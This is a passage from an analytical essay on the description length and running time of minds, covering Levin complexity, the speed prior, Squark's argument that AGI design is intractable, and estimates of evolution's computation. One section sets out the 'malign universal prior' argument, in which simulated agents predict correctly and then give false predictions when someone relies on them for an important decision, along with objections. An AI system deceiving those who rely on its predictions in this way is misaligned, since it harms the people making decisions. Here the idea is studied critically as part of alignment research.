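The length of the read-out is harder to judge, and it depends on the form in which the program must output the mind. If a mind is just a physical pattern, the program can print the cells inside the rectangle and stop, with almost no decoding. The pattern would only work as a mind in a world with the same laws, but the program already contains those laws.

An engineer would probably want a mind that can take questions and give answers. The program must then specify which cells carry the mind's sensations, which carry its actions, and how both correspond to words. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls such a translation between a physical universe and an agent's experience a "bridge rule", and says it would probably take more bits to describe than the laws of physics, but fewer than the state of the universe. Xu similarly considers a program that simulates the whole universe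 to predict what one person will type, and expects the "pick out the typing" part to be very complicated.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more concrete case in the discussion of Michael Cohen's *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. If our physics were the Game of Life, a program that output the contents of a hard drive would need to detect the magnetisation of a small piece of metal as the drive moved through the grid at high speed, and the rules of Life would hardly help it do this.

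A decoder that engineers could write in 100 kilobytes would take 800,000 bits, about 1/7,500 of the genome's length. But if it needed something like a modern image classifier, with 100 million numbers of 16 bits each, it would take 1.6 billion bits, over a quarter of the genome's length. So it isn't safe to assume that a short decoder would be enough for a brain that nobody built to be read.

The board's inhabitants could make the description much shorter by writing out a mind as a program for a very simple computer and putting the first 1,100 binary digits of pi in front of it. Our program could then search the board for those digits and print whatever came next. The search instruction would be short because the digits of pi have a short description. Even with 10^300 places to look, the probability of those digits turning up by accident would be only about 10^−31. If only one message in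 a million contained a mind, counting through the messages to reach it would add about 20 bits.

The decoder is then part of what evolved, so it adds nothing to the length of the program. That seems a fair use of the simplicity argument, but it requires a civilisation that leaves readable records, which is a much stronger condition than a universe that contains minds.

### What accidents add

Minds may evolve only after a very lucky accident, but this would add little to the description. Suppose a short rule generates a numbered list of random-looking starting boards, and a fraction P of them lead to a mind. The first success will probably come around number 1/P, and writing that number down takes about log₂(1/P) bits. An accident with a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits.

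If the probability is one in 10^1000, the number takes 1,000 × 3.3219 ≈ 3,322 bits, or about 415 bytes, which is roughly 70 words of plain English. Adding the 997-bit address brings the total to 4,319 bits. The genome is still more than a million times longer.

Finding the right board would require trying about 10^1000 of them, and each might have to run for 10^200 ticks. For comparison, the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So a universe in which minds are nearly inevitable and one in which they are extremely improbable can differ by only 3,300 bits of description.

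### Some mind, this mind and the concept of a mind

That calculation was for any mind at all, and a particular mind can need a far longer description, because the description has to include every chance event that shaped it. If one letter in a genome of three billion changes at random, recording which letter changed takes about 31.5 bits, and recording which of the three other letters replaced it takes another 1.6. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about the simulated tournament. If someone made a few million random changes to the artificial biology, the description length would rise sharply, because no short rule generates those changes.

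The tournament also shows how much description length depends on choosing a convenient target. Describing the winner requires no bits beyond the program, which already includes the instruction "print the winner". Specifying an arbitrary losing competitor out of the 10^44 can take another 146 bits.

Yudkowsky draws a strange conclusion from this. If a 400-bit program unfolded into a civilisation spanning a whole universe, one particular human brain would have a much longer description than that entire civilisation. Picking out a single mind within the civilisation could also take far more than 400 bits, but the civilisation as a whole would be far more capable than either mind. Description length therefore doesn't measure intelligence, and the long description of a particular mind doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working one.

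Describing a mind is also different from describing the concept of a mind. "The third house on the left" picks out a house without explaining what a house is, and an address on the Life board can pick out a mind in the same way. A description of the concept would be a program that takes any pattern and decides whether it is a mind. The 2015 critic doubted that such a program could be short. The critic's own brain could recognise agents, but nobody knew how to write down how it did so, and the nearest artificial equivalents were image classifiers with huge numbers of learned parameters. The defender suggested that agents are things that can take part in game-like interactions, but the critic thought it would be just as hard to write a program that recognises those interactions.

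An evolved mind could do the recognising if we could show it a pattern and understand its answer. But the critic pointed out that an alien AGI might not share our concept. It might have a family of related concepts, with distinctions humans don't notice or care about.

The phrase "run this universe for long enough" can mean two things. If it means "run it until a mind appears", the program has to contain a test for minds. It could also mean "run it for t steps and print what is at this address", in which case the program only needs some numbers, which add little to its length. But whoever writes the program has to know those numbers. The obvious way to find them is to run the universe and recognise a mind when one appears, which takes both the computation and the test that the short description left out.

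### Evolved agents in the universal prior

The same sum appears in a dispute about how an ideal reasoner should make predictions. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length, proposed in the 1960s that before seeing any evidence we should give every string of data a probability based on the programs that produce it:

P_U(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p for which U(p) = x.

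The universal prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out an equivalent approach, in which the reasoner mixes all the predictors in a standard list and gives predictor number i the weight 2^(−K(i)). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that the prior cannot be the universal foundation for science that its supporters want, because it depends on the choice of computer and nobody can compute it. The prior is still useful for asking which kinds of explanation are short.

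Christiano argued that some of the short programs in the universal prior contain evolved agents. Xu illustrates the argument with the task of predicting what a person will type. A program could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universe's starting conditions are probably simpler than Earth's, so the program that simulates the whole universe may be the shortest of the three, even including the code needed to locate the typing. But a program could also simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Those inhabitants might work out that their behaviour affects the universal prior. They could then predict our data correctly for a long time and give a false prediction when someone was relying on it for an important decision.

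Xu estimates that specifying such a universe takes about 16 bytes, with 6 for the Game of Life (perhaps 4 in real information), 8 for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells, and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every so many ticks". He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he estimates that someone using the prior for an important decision would have a million bytes of data or more.

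The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are the weakest part of this estimate. Xu's reference points are a 10-cell pattern in Life that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant called HighLife. But the experiments with digital soups showed that self-copying is a long way from intelligence. An 8-by-8 square has only 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, possible patterns, so Xu is in effect assuming that at least one of them leads to intelligent life. The upper end of his range, 1,000 bytes, is safer because it allows for odds as low as about one in 10^2400, though even that is no guarantee.

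One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu answers that the program contains the laws of a universe whose inhabitants devise the plan to cheat, so the plan doesn't have to be written into the program. By the same simplicity argument as before, the agents' intentions add nothing to the program's length, just as their brains don't.

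Wyeth notices that the argument works only if the short description of intelligence is indirect, by way of a simple universe that evolves it. If there were a short direct description, a program could use it to locate the person making predictions in our own universe, and the simpler universe would be unnecessary. He came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. The other universe has to evolve life that cares about influencing distant universes and has the computing power to do it. That life may also have to evolve fairly early, because specifying a very late moment could take many bits. In reply to a related worry, Xu says that large numbers can have short descriptions. Both points are correct. A round number like 10^(10^100) takes only a few characters to write, but a typical number of that size takes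 more than 10^100 bits, so a late moment has a short description only if the program can use any moment that is easy to specify.

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi argues that the conclusion doesn't require the universal prior, and that a more general argument can replace that part.

Cohen objects that the inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot see which of their actions affect the program's output. In Cohen's example, the computer has 80 possible situations, and in each it may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, so the inhabitants are missing about 127 bits of information, which they cannot work out however intelligent they are. Building a huge beacon won't necessarily help, because the output may not depend on it.

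Christiano replies that an honest program, one that simulates our universe to predict what a camera records, has the same problem. It also needs a rule for reading the camera, and nobody built the camera to make that rule short. A civilisation that wanted its message read could send it through many channels at once, including star-sized clumps of matter and the highest-energy events in its universe, and ignore the rules it couldn't influence. Cohen and Christiano agree that a universe with evolved agents in it may take very few bits to specify, but they disagree about how many more bits it takes to extract a particular message.

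## Running time and Levin complexity

A thing can have a short description and still be impossible to obtain from it. The Game of Life program that might print a mind would fit on a page, but nobody could run it, because updating 10^100 cells 10^200 times takes 10^300 steps. If each of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had carried out 10^18 steps a second since the universe began, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, together they would have completed about 4 × 10^115 steps.

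No general rule limits how long a short program can run. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) defines the busy beaver function as the longest finite running time of any program of n bits or fewer, and this function grows faster than any computable function. The shortest program for a thing may be one of these slow ones. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) prove in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* that there is an infinite sequence of strings whose shortest programs have running times that also outgrow every computable function. The shortest program for a mind might therefore be too slow to use, and a longer program that finishes sooner might be much better.

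### Adding time to length

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both. Apart from rounding, *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines the Levin complexity of x as

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that output x within t steps,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as making the program one bit longer.

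Levin complexity counts running time only through its logarithm, so doubling the time adds just one bit. Suppose a 5,000-bit program prints some string in 8,192 steps, or 2^13. Its total is 5,000 + 13 = 5,013. If a 300-bit program prints the same string in 2^400 steps, its total is only 700, so the string's Levin complexity is at most 700. But 2^400 is about 10^120, and the atoms in the example above could not have finished that program either.

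The price is just as low for evolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the computation in all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history is about 10^41 FLOP. If each operation is one step, this adds

log₂(10^41) = 41 × 3.3219 ≈ 136 bits,

or 17 bytes, which is just enough to store the words "natural selection". If simulating the creatures' surroundings took a billion times more computation than their brains did, that would add another 30 bits. The operations still have to happen, though. A machine that performs 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 3 × 10^15 years for 10^41 FLOP, over 200,000 times the present age of the universe.

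### Searching through every program

The exchange rate of one bit for one doubling comes from a method of search. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with a simple case. If you have two algorithms for a problem and don't know which is faster, you can run them in turns and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster one would have taken alone. Levin's universal search does the same with all possible programs, and gives the shorter ones more time:

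```
for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for every program p of length at most i:
        run p for 2^(i - length of p) steps
        if p prints an answer that passes the test, stop
```

A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps will finish in round 30, because 2^(30 − 20) = 1,024. So will a 10-bit program that needs about a million steps. In general, an answer turns up in the round whose number is its Levin complexity, rounded up. The method usually uses programs written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for round i to at most 2^i steps. The rounds up to 30 therefore take fewer than 2^31 steps in total, or about two billion. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gives the general result that the procedure produces everything with a Levin complexity of at most k within 2^(k+1) steps.

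In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, the reissue of a 1984 paper, Levin (2026) states that no method solves this kind of problem faster than universal search by more than a constant factor. If the best algorithm for a family of problems takes 8,000 bits to write down, universal search may be slower by a factor of 2^8000, or about 10^2408. This factor is called constant because it doesn't change as the problems get larger. Hutter says that practical versions have relied on a well-chosen programming language, training tasks of increasing difficulty and the reuse of earlier solutions, so people have had to supply knowledge to get useful answers.

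The method also needs a quick way to check candidate solutions. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) lists this among its assumptions, and Hutter notes that the running time of 2 to the power of the Levin complexity leaves out checking time. A computer can quickly check whether two numbers multiply to give a third, but nobody knows a quick way to check whether a program is a robust, adaptive mind. The obvious way is to put it in many unfamiliar situations and watch what it does.

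### Known programs and unknown bits

Levin complexity counts an extra bit of program length the same as a doubling of running time, but someone who already has the program only has to run it. If a 1,000-bit program prints a mind after 10^41 steps, the mind's Levin complexity is at most about 1,136 bits. Running the program takes 10^41 steps, while finding it by universal search may take 2^1136, or about 10^342. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, about 10^301, and if only one of them works and the failures give no hints, a searcher should expect to try about half of them.

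Simulated physics belongs with the known programs. If physicists knew the laws and a suitable starting state, they could run the simulation without trying other candidate laws of the same length.

Anyone who simulated Life to produce a mind would still have to find the mind in the output. Universal search would treat the mind's address as part of an unknown program, and restart the simulation for each of the 10^300 possible addresses. Running the simulation once and testing every place along the way would take much less computation. Finding the address would then multiply the work by the number of steps in one test, however many places there are. But this requires a test that recognises minds.

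*The New AI* describes an extreme case, a very short program that generates and runs every possible program. If our universe is computable, every human mind is somewhere in that program's output. But finding a particular result in the output can be hard, as Schmidhuber shows with Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. No program can calculate all of Omega's digits. The short program still takes at most on the order of n × 2^n steps to print the first n binary digits, but only because it prints every string of n binary digits, and there is no fast way to tell which one is right.

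### The speed prior and logical depth

Schmidhuber used running time to revise the universal prior, which ignores it. In his speed prior, a program's weight also halves whenever its running time doubles. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a close variant:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t over all programs p that output x, where t is the running time of p.

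If our universe were a sample from Schmidhuber's prior, the chance that it would last 1,000 times longer than it has so far would be at most about one in 1,000. Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that neither is computable in polynomial time.

The physicist Charles Bennett objected to any fixed exchange rate between bits and time. His measure, logical depth, is the number of steps in an object's most plausible history. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. A program that contains a million digits of pi and prints them is fast but far longer than a program that calculates them, so it is a poor explanation of where the digits came from.

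A random string is shallow because a program that quotes it is fast and about as short as possible. A string of zeros is shallow too, because a short loop prints it quickly. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, gives a fossil as an example of a deep object, since it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. Age alone doesn't make an object deep, because an old rock isn't deep if a computer could quickly simulate how it aged.

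| Measure | What it charges for | Effect of 10^41 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits of program | None |
| Levin complexity | Bits of program, plus log₂ of the steps | Adds 136 bits |
| Speed prior | Length and time, by lowering a program's weight | Divides the weight by 10^41 |
| Logical depth | Steps, ignoring programs that are needlessly long | A depth of 10^41, unless a program about as short is faster |

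Bennett imagines a deterministic pseudorandom rule deciding every accident in Earth's history. The living things in that world would have very short descriptions, like the winner of Yudkowsky's simulated tournament, but they would be about as deep as real ones. Depth seems closer to what people mean when they say that a brain can't be simple. But the depth of brains doesn't show that producing something equally capable must take a lot of computation, because nobody has ruled out a short, fast program that does it.

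Depth also obeys what Bennett calls a slow growth law. A fast process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability, but it can easily copy a deep one. A flask of sterile broth won't quickly produce bacteria by itself, but a single bacterium added to it will soon multiply and fill the flask.

### An argument that minds are hard to find

Squark's LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design* uses Levin complexity to argue that there is a significant probability that designing an AGI from scratch is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. On this view, evolution succeeded through extraordinary luck.

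Squark's argument starts from an analogy with NP-complete problems. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, and it is NP-complete if a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists. Squark compares an AGI to a "magic wand", because people could hand any problem to it, and suspects that such wands are mathematically impossible. Squark also points out that Solomonoff's ideal form of prediction becomes computable if limited to programs that run for at most T steps, but the calculation then takes about T × 2^T steps, or about 10^32 for T = 100. A fast solver for NP-complete problems would make this calculation tractable, under some assumptions about accuracy.

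One commenter replied that human-level intelligence must be possible, because humans have it. Squark agreed, and said only the design was hard. Near the end of the discussion, *Computation complexity of AGI design* says that an AGI must be efficient once designed, "otherwise it wouldn't count as an AGI".

Others objected that hard problems often have good heuristics. Finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities is NP-hard, but people routinely find routes that are good enough. Squark answered that a complexity bound applies to every algorithm, including heuristics, and that there are also theories of approximate and average-case difficulty. Another commenter added that for some problems even a close approximation is intractable if NP-complete problems are. Both points are true, but they support Squark's argument only if someone proves such a bound for designing minds, and the post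 offers only a conjecture. Other researchers have since published intractability proofs for related problems. A worst-case bound would also leave open whether the typical case is easy.

Squark made a more damaging concession in reply to the first comment. Even if the difficulty of designing an AGI grows exponentially, reaching the human level might still be feasible with the resources we have, because an exponential curve can start very low. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the related criticism that people who call ideal decision-making intractable tend not to explain why this should limit what humans or AI systems can do.

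### Do intelligent programs have a large Levin complexity?

To make the analogy exact, Squark treats intelligence as a score. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one that is roughly a program's average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Designing an AGI then means finding a program with a high score, and Squark guesses that such programs have a large Levin complexity.

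One commenter objected that Levin complexity makes running time negligible because it counts only the logarithm. A search that takes 2^100 years adds only about 160 bits, while the problem it solves may take several kilobytes to write down. The commenter proposed adding the running time itself to the program's length. That would be a better measure for someone who already has the program and wants to run it. But Squark was asking how hard the program is to find, and the logarithm suits that question because each extra bit doubles the work of universal search.

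The same commenter noticed a loophole. A program could quickly print an "AGI" that spends its first 2^100 years searching for a real one. Squark replied that the score penalises slow programs, so the printed program would not count as intelligent, which seems right.

Levin complexity also limits methods much cleverer than universal search. Suppose a method, together with all the data it uses, takes L bits to write down and produces a particular mind in t steps. The method is a program for that mind, so L + log₂ t is at least the mind's Levin complexity. If that complexity is 1,000 bits, a 200-bit method takes at least 2^800 steps, but a 1,000-bit (125-byte) method may take very few. Engineers start with far more information than that, and some of it is about minds. The conjecture implies that they will fail only if minds have a large Levin complexity even given everything the engineers know.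 The post doesn't argue for this stronger claim.

Another objection was that engineers need only an adequate program, not the shortest or the best one. How much this helps depends on how common adequate programs are. If only one 1,000-bit string works, a blind searcher faces about 10^301 candidates, but if one string in a thousand works, the searcher needs about a thousand tries. Squark agreed that nobody needs the best program, but still thought a proof that finding it is NP-hard would be some evidence that designing an AGI is infeasible. It would be weak evidence, and the useful quantity is the Levin complexity of the easiest adequate mind, for which nobody in the discussion had an estimate.

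One critic argued that Levin complexity is the wrong measure of difficulty, using a cipher as the example. A stream cipher turns a short secret key into a long stream of bits that looks random. The stream has low Levin complexity, because the cipher is a short, fast program and the key might add only 128 bits. But as far as anyone knows, predicting the stream requires finding the key among 2^128 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^38. Checking them all at 10^18 per second would take about ten trillion years. A score that gives simple environments more weight would therefore give this one a lot of weight, although no feasible mind could predict it.

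Squark's reply compared the score to an exam. If a question is too hard for every candidate, they all get zero for it and their ranking doesn't change. The critic worried instead that anyone who designs an agent with guaranteed performance on such an exam will get one that needs impossible resources, and may wrongly conclude that practical general intelligence is impossible. Squark answered that the score doesn't require guarantees. That keeps the ranking valid, but the critic's point still weakens the conjecture, because the difficulty of an ideal that covers unbreakable ciphers is weak evidence about minds that only have to manage in a world like ours.

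### An easy module and a hard one

Evolution is the obvious counterexample to the conjecture. If it reliably produces minds, then simulating it is a way to produce them, which takes about 10^41 operations plus those needed to simulate the surroundings. That is far beyond any computer, but vastly less than 10^301.

Squark answers that evolution isn't reliable, and that we see only its success because nobody exists to notice in the places where it failed. If its chance of success on each planet were one in 10^1000, as in the Life boards example, someone who didn't know which planet to simulate would have to try about 10^1000 of them.

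Human intelligence seems to have appeared quickly and recently. This is a problem for the account, because lucky steps should be spread fairly evenly over a planet's history. Squark therefore divides intelligence into an "easy" module, which selection can improve, and a "hard" module, which contains most of the Levin complexity. At first, our ancestors had an early version of the easy module that worked with a crude substitute for the hard one. Then the hard module appeared by chance in some chimp-like ancestor, and selection quickly adapted the easy module to it.

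This fits the timing, but Squark introduced the two modules to make it fit and doesn't identify either in a real brain. One commenter objected that if the hard step came after the chimpanzee, a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities should be relatively easy to build, whereas computers had mastered chess and scheduling long before they could see or move about in a jungle. Others noted that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are intelligent too, which makes a lucky step less likely. Squark replied that the hard step might not lie between chimpanzees and humans, and was more confident that it existed than about where it was.

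After a commenter recommended a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on evolution and observer selection effects, Squark added a note to the post calling its own treatment of the subject "unforgivably oversimplified". Squark still expected a proper analysis to support the conclusion and hoped to write one.

### Copying instead of designing

Squark concluded that people would have to copy the hard module from the human brain. They could then improve the easy module or write a new one, but inventing a better hard module would again be intractable. When a critic suggested that human creativity comes from many ordinary heuristics working together, Squark replied that these heuristics are "so heuristic" that nobody could practically invent them without copying them.

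Copying a brain would avoid the search. Bennett's slow growth law allows it, since a brain, like the bacterium in the flask, is a deep object that already exists. Copying also doesn't require finding the brain's shortest description, which could be very difficult even with the brain available to study. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if its short programs are hard to work out from the object itself, and encrypted messages are probably like this.

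But the argument doesn't show that the copying has to be so literal. Any information about how minds work leaves fewer bits to find, and each bit known halves a blind search. One commenter pointed out that every human embryo grows a thinking brain from a few tens of thousands of genes, as reliably as dogs and insects grow theirs. Even if this process first arose by a fluke, it now works repeatedly, and people can study how.

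## The computation evolution performed, in brains and in the environment

If the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution is wrong by a factor of a billion, a Levin complexity based on it would hardly change, but running the computation could take a billion years instead of one. The total depends on which creatures we count, how much computation we think a nerve cell performs, and whether we include the creatures' environment.

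### Counting insects

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They started with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because they thought the insights useful for AI lie in how nervous systems are built. This leaves out bacteria and similar cells, of which about 5 × 10^30 are alive today. They counted neurons rather than animals because testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary program, and testing here would mean simulating a brain as it grows, learns and acts.

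Their count goes as follows:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
2. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons. If every insect had that many, there would be 10^24 insect neurons.
3. Multiplying by ten to allow for birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and other animals gives 10^25 neurons.

The second step is deliberately generous. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Humans hardly affect the count, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, which is less than a ten-millionth of the total.

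Nearly all these neurons therefore belonged to animals that were not our ancestors. We should still count them, because nobody could have picked our line in advance, just as we would count the losing tickets in the cost of winning a lottery.

The next input is the number of calculations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how detailed the simulation is. Shulman and Bostrom give figures for several kinds of model. They assume the computer simulates a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than evolution did. The required speed is 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the number of calculations per neuron per simulated second. Multiplying this speed by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of calculations.

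| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

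Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with the table, but the lower is a thousand times too low. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation every 17 minutes, and the least demanding model they describe needs about one operation per second. This looks like an arithmetic error. Correcting it makes a straightforward rerun slightly harder, so their conclusion that one was far out of reach still holds.

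The speed also depends on the arbitrary choice of a one-year run. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed but the same total, so only the totals can be compared with Cotra's figure. The published range of speeds converts to totals between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and the corrected range starts at 3 × 10^41.

The amount of computation assumed per neuron affects this estimate far more than anything else, because it varies by a factor of 10^10. Assuming that insects average 3,000 neurons instead of 100,000 would lower the insect neuron count by a factor of about 30, and counting from 600 million years ago instead of a billion would reduce the total by less than half.

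### Counting worms

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when companies would be able to afford the computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the unknown requirement with several quantities from biology. The largest, called the evolution anchor, is her estimate that evolution performed 10^41 FLOP. She calculated it by multiplying a length of time by a rate of computation.

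Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

For the rate, she uses nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil and water in enormous numbers. Between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any time. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she assumes that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 worms, the total rate is 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24, which is nearly as much, but there were far fewer humans for almost all of history. So Cotra takes the average ancestor to have been about as powerful as a nematode, with 10^21 individuals alive at a time:

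10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

The figure 10^25 is the number of neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate and the number of operations per second in Cotra's. The two totals agree if each neuron performs about one operation per second, the lowest rate of any model in the table.

Cotra assumes a higher rate of computation per neuron than that. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, the neurons Shulman and Bostrom count would have performed 10^43 FLOP in a billion years. This is a hundred times Cotra's total because they count about 30 times as many neurons over three times as long. The two estimates agree fairly closely, given that both are rough and start from different animals.

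Cotra's estimate also depends most on how much computation each neuron is assumed to need. The number of nematodes is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. But with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a worm would need about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s instead of 10^4, and the total would rise from 10^41 to 4 × 10^45 FLOP. With one operation per neuron per second, the total would fall to 3 × 10^39. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own text gives 10^41.

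Better measurements of neurons are not enough to choose between these models. A simulation needs only the details that affect what a creature does, and nobody knows how many of a neuron's details do, in humans or in worms. Ahuja and Schmidt point out in a 2023 draft review, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, that the source of Cotra's figure for the human brain discusses values from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

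Cotra says that she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly, and treats 10^41 as the middle of a wide range. She says the figure may be too low because it omits whatever came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. But she also thinks engineers could easily improve on evolution in other ways, so she leaves the figure unchanged as a rough compromise.

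### Counts that do not start from neurons

Cells other than neurons also process information, since every cell reads its genes. The writer Eric Baum has argued that some of evolution's progress towards intelligence came before brains, in how genomes are organised. An estimate of evolution's computation based on DNA would include the bacteria and plants that the other estimates omit.

In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) estimated the number of DNA bases in all living things by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome size. Bacteria and similar cells number 5 × 10^30, with 3.2 million bases each, so they contain 1.6 × 10^37 bases. Plants have fewer cells but much larger genomes, and contain 3.6 × 10^37. The total is 5.3 × 10^37 bases, give or take about two-thirds, and animals have less than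 1% of the total.

To turn this into a speed, they used the rate of transcription, the process in which an enzyme called a polymerase moves along the DNA and copies it into RNA. A polymerase copies about 30 bases per second. If all the DNA were being transcribed,

5.3 × 10^37 bases × 30 per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^39 nucleotide operations per second.

At this rate, life would perform 5 × 10^55 operations in a billion years, 500 trillion times Cotra's 10^41. But Landenmark and colleagues describe the rate as a potential one, and say that nobody knows how much of the world's DNA is being transcribed at any moment. Actively growing *E. coli* transcribe about a quarter of their genes, and the share in the wild is probably much lower.

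The potential speed is also physically impossible. Multiplying the number of bases by 30 assumes a separate polymerase on each base, but a polymerase covers a few dozen bases. It would also take too much energy. *Life's Energy and Information* reports an estimate by the physicist Victor Gorshkov based on the energy captured by photosynthesis. At about 10^−21 joules per bit, roughly the minimum for ordinary computation, all life together could process about 10^35 bits per second. Copying a base takes more than 10^−21 joules, so 1.6 × 10^39 operations per second would need at least 1.6 × 10^18 watts, over ten times what Earth absorbs from the Sun.

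Gorshkov's rate gives about 3 × 10^51 bit operations over a billion years, which happens to match the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. This figure is an upper limit set by the available energy, and is little evidence of how living things used that energy. It also depends on what we count as processing a bit. Copying a base is a different operation from adding two numbers, so neither total converts directly to FLOP. Most of this activity keeps cells alive, so an engineer whose creatures run on electricity would not need it.

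Ege Erdil, a researcher whose notes Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, estimated FLOP directly from energy. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year. Under Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit rises with temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of outer space, a year's sunlight could power about 10^47 erasures. Erdil reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer, one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. This leaves 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

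Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve the estimate by assuming that energy was converted into computation as efficiently as in a human body or brain. They got upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. These limits are hard to reproduce. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and at that efficiency a billion years of sunlight would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The published limits must therefore depend on large further reductions, and I doubt anyone could justify those to within a factor of a thousand.

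We also can't use an energy count to estimate how much energy a computer would need to rerun evolution. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself. A detailed simulation of the air around a falling leaf, for example, needs a large computer.

### The cost of a world

The leaf is part of a more general objection to the evolution anchor. Sempere argued in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that we cannot work out how neurons behave without knowing what stimuli reach them, which requires simulating a world. His example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Running it requires keeping track of the board as well as the neural network. For evolving animals, the equivalent of the board would include food, weather and predators. Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt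 discuss, adds that the creatures need simulated bodies to connect their brains to this world.

A programmer would therefore have to pay an environment cost, the computation needed to simulate the world in which creatures are tested.

Sempere gives two examples of how much computation simulating the environment might take. The smaller is the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The larger is an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere. A British supercomputer built for weather and climate simulation runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and simulating anything below the atmosphere would take more. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, the two machines would perform 5 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

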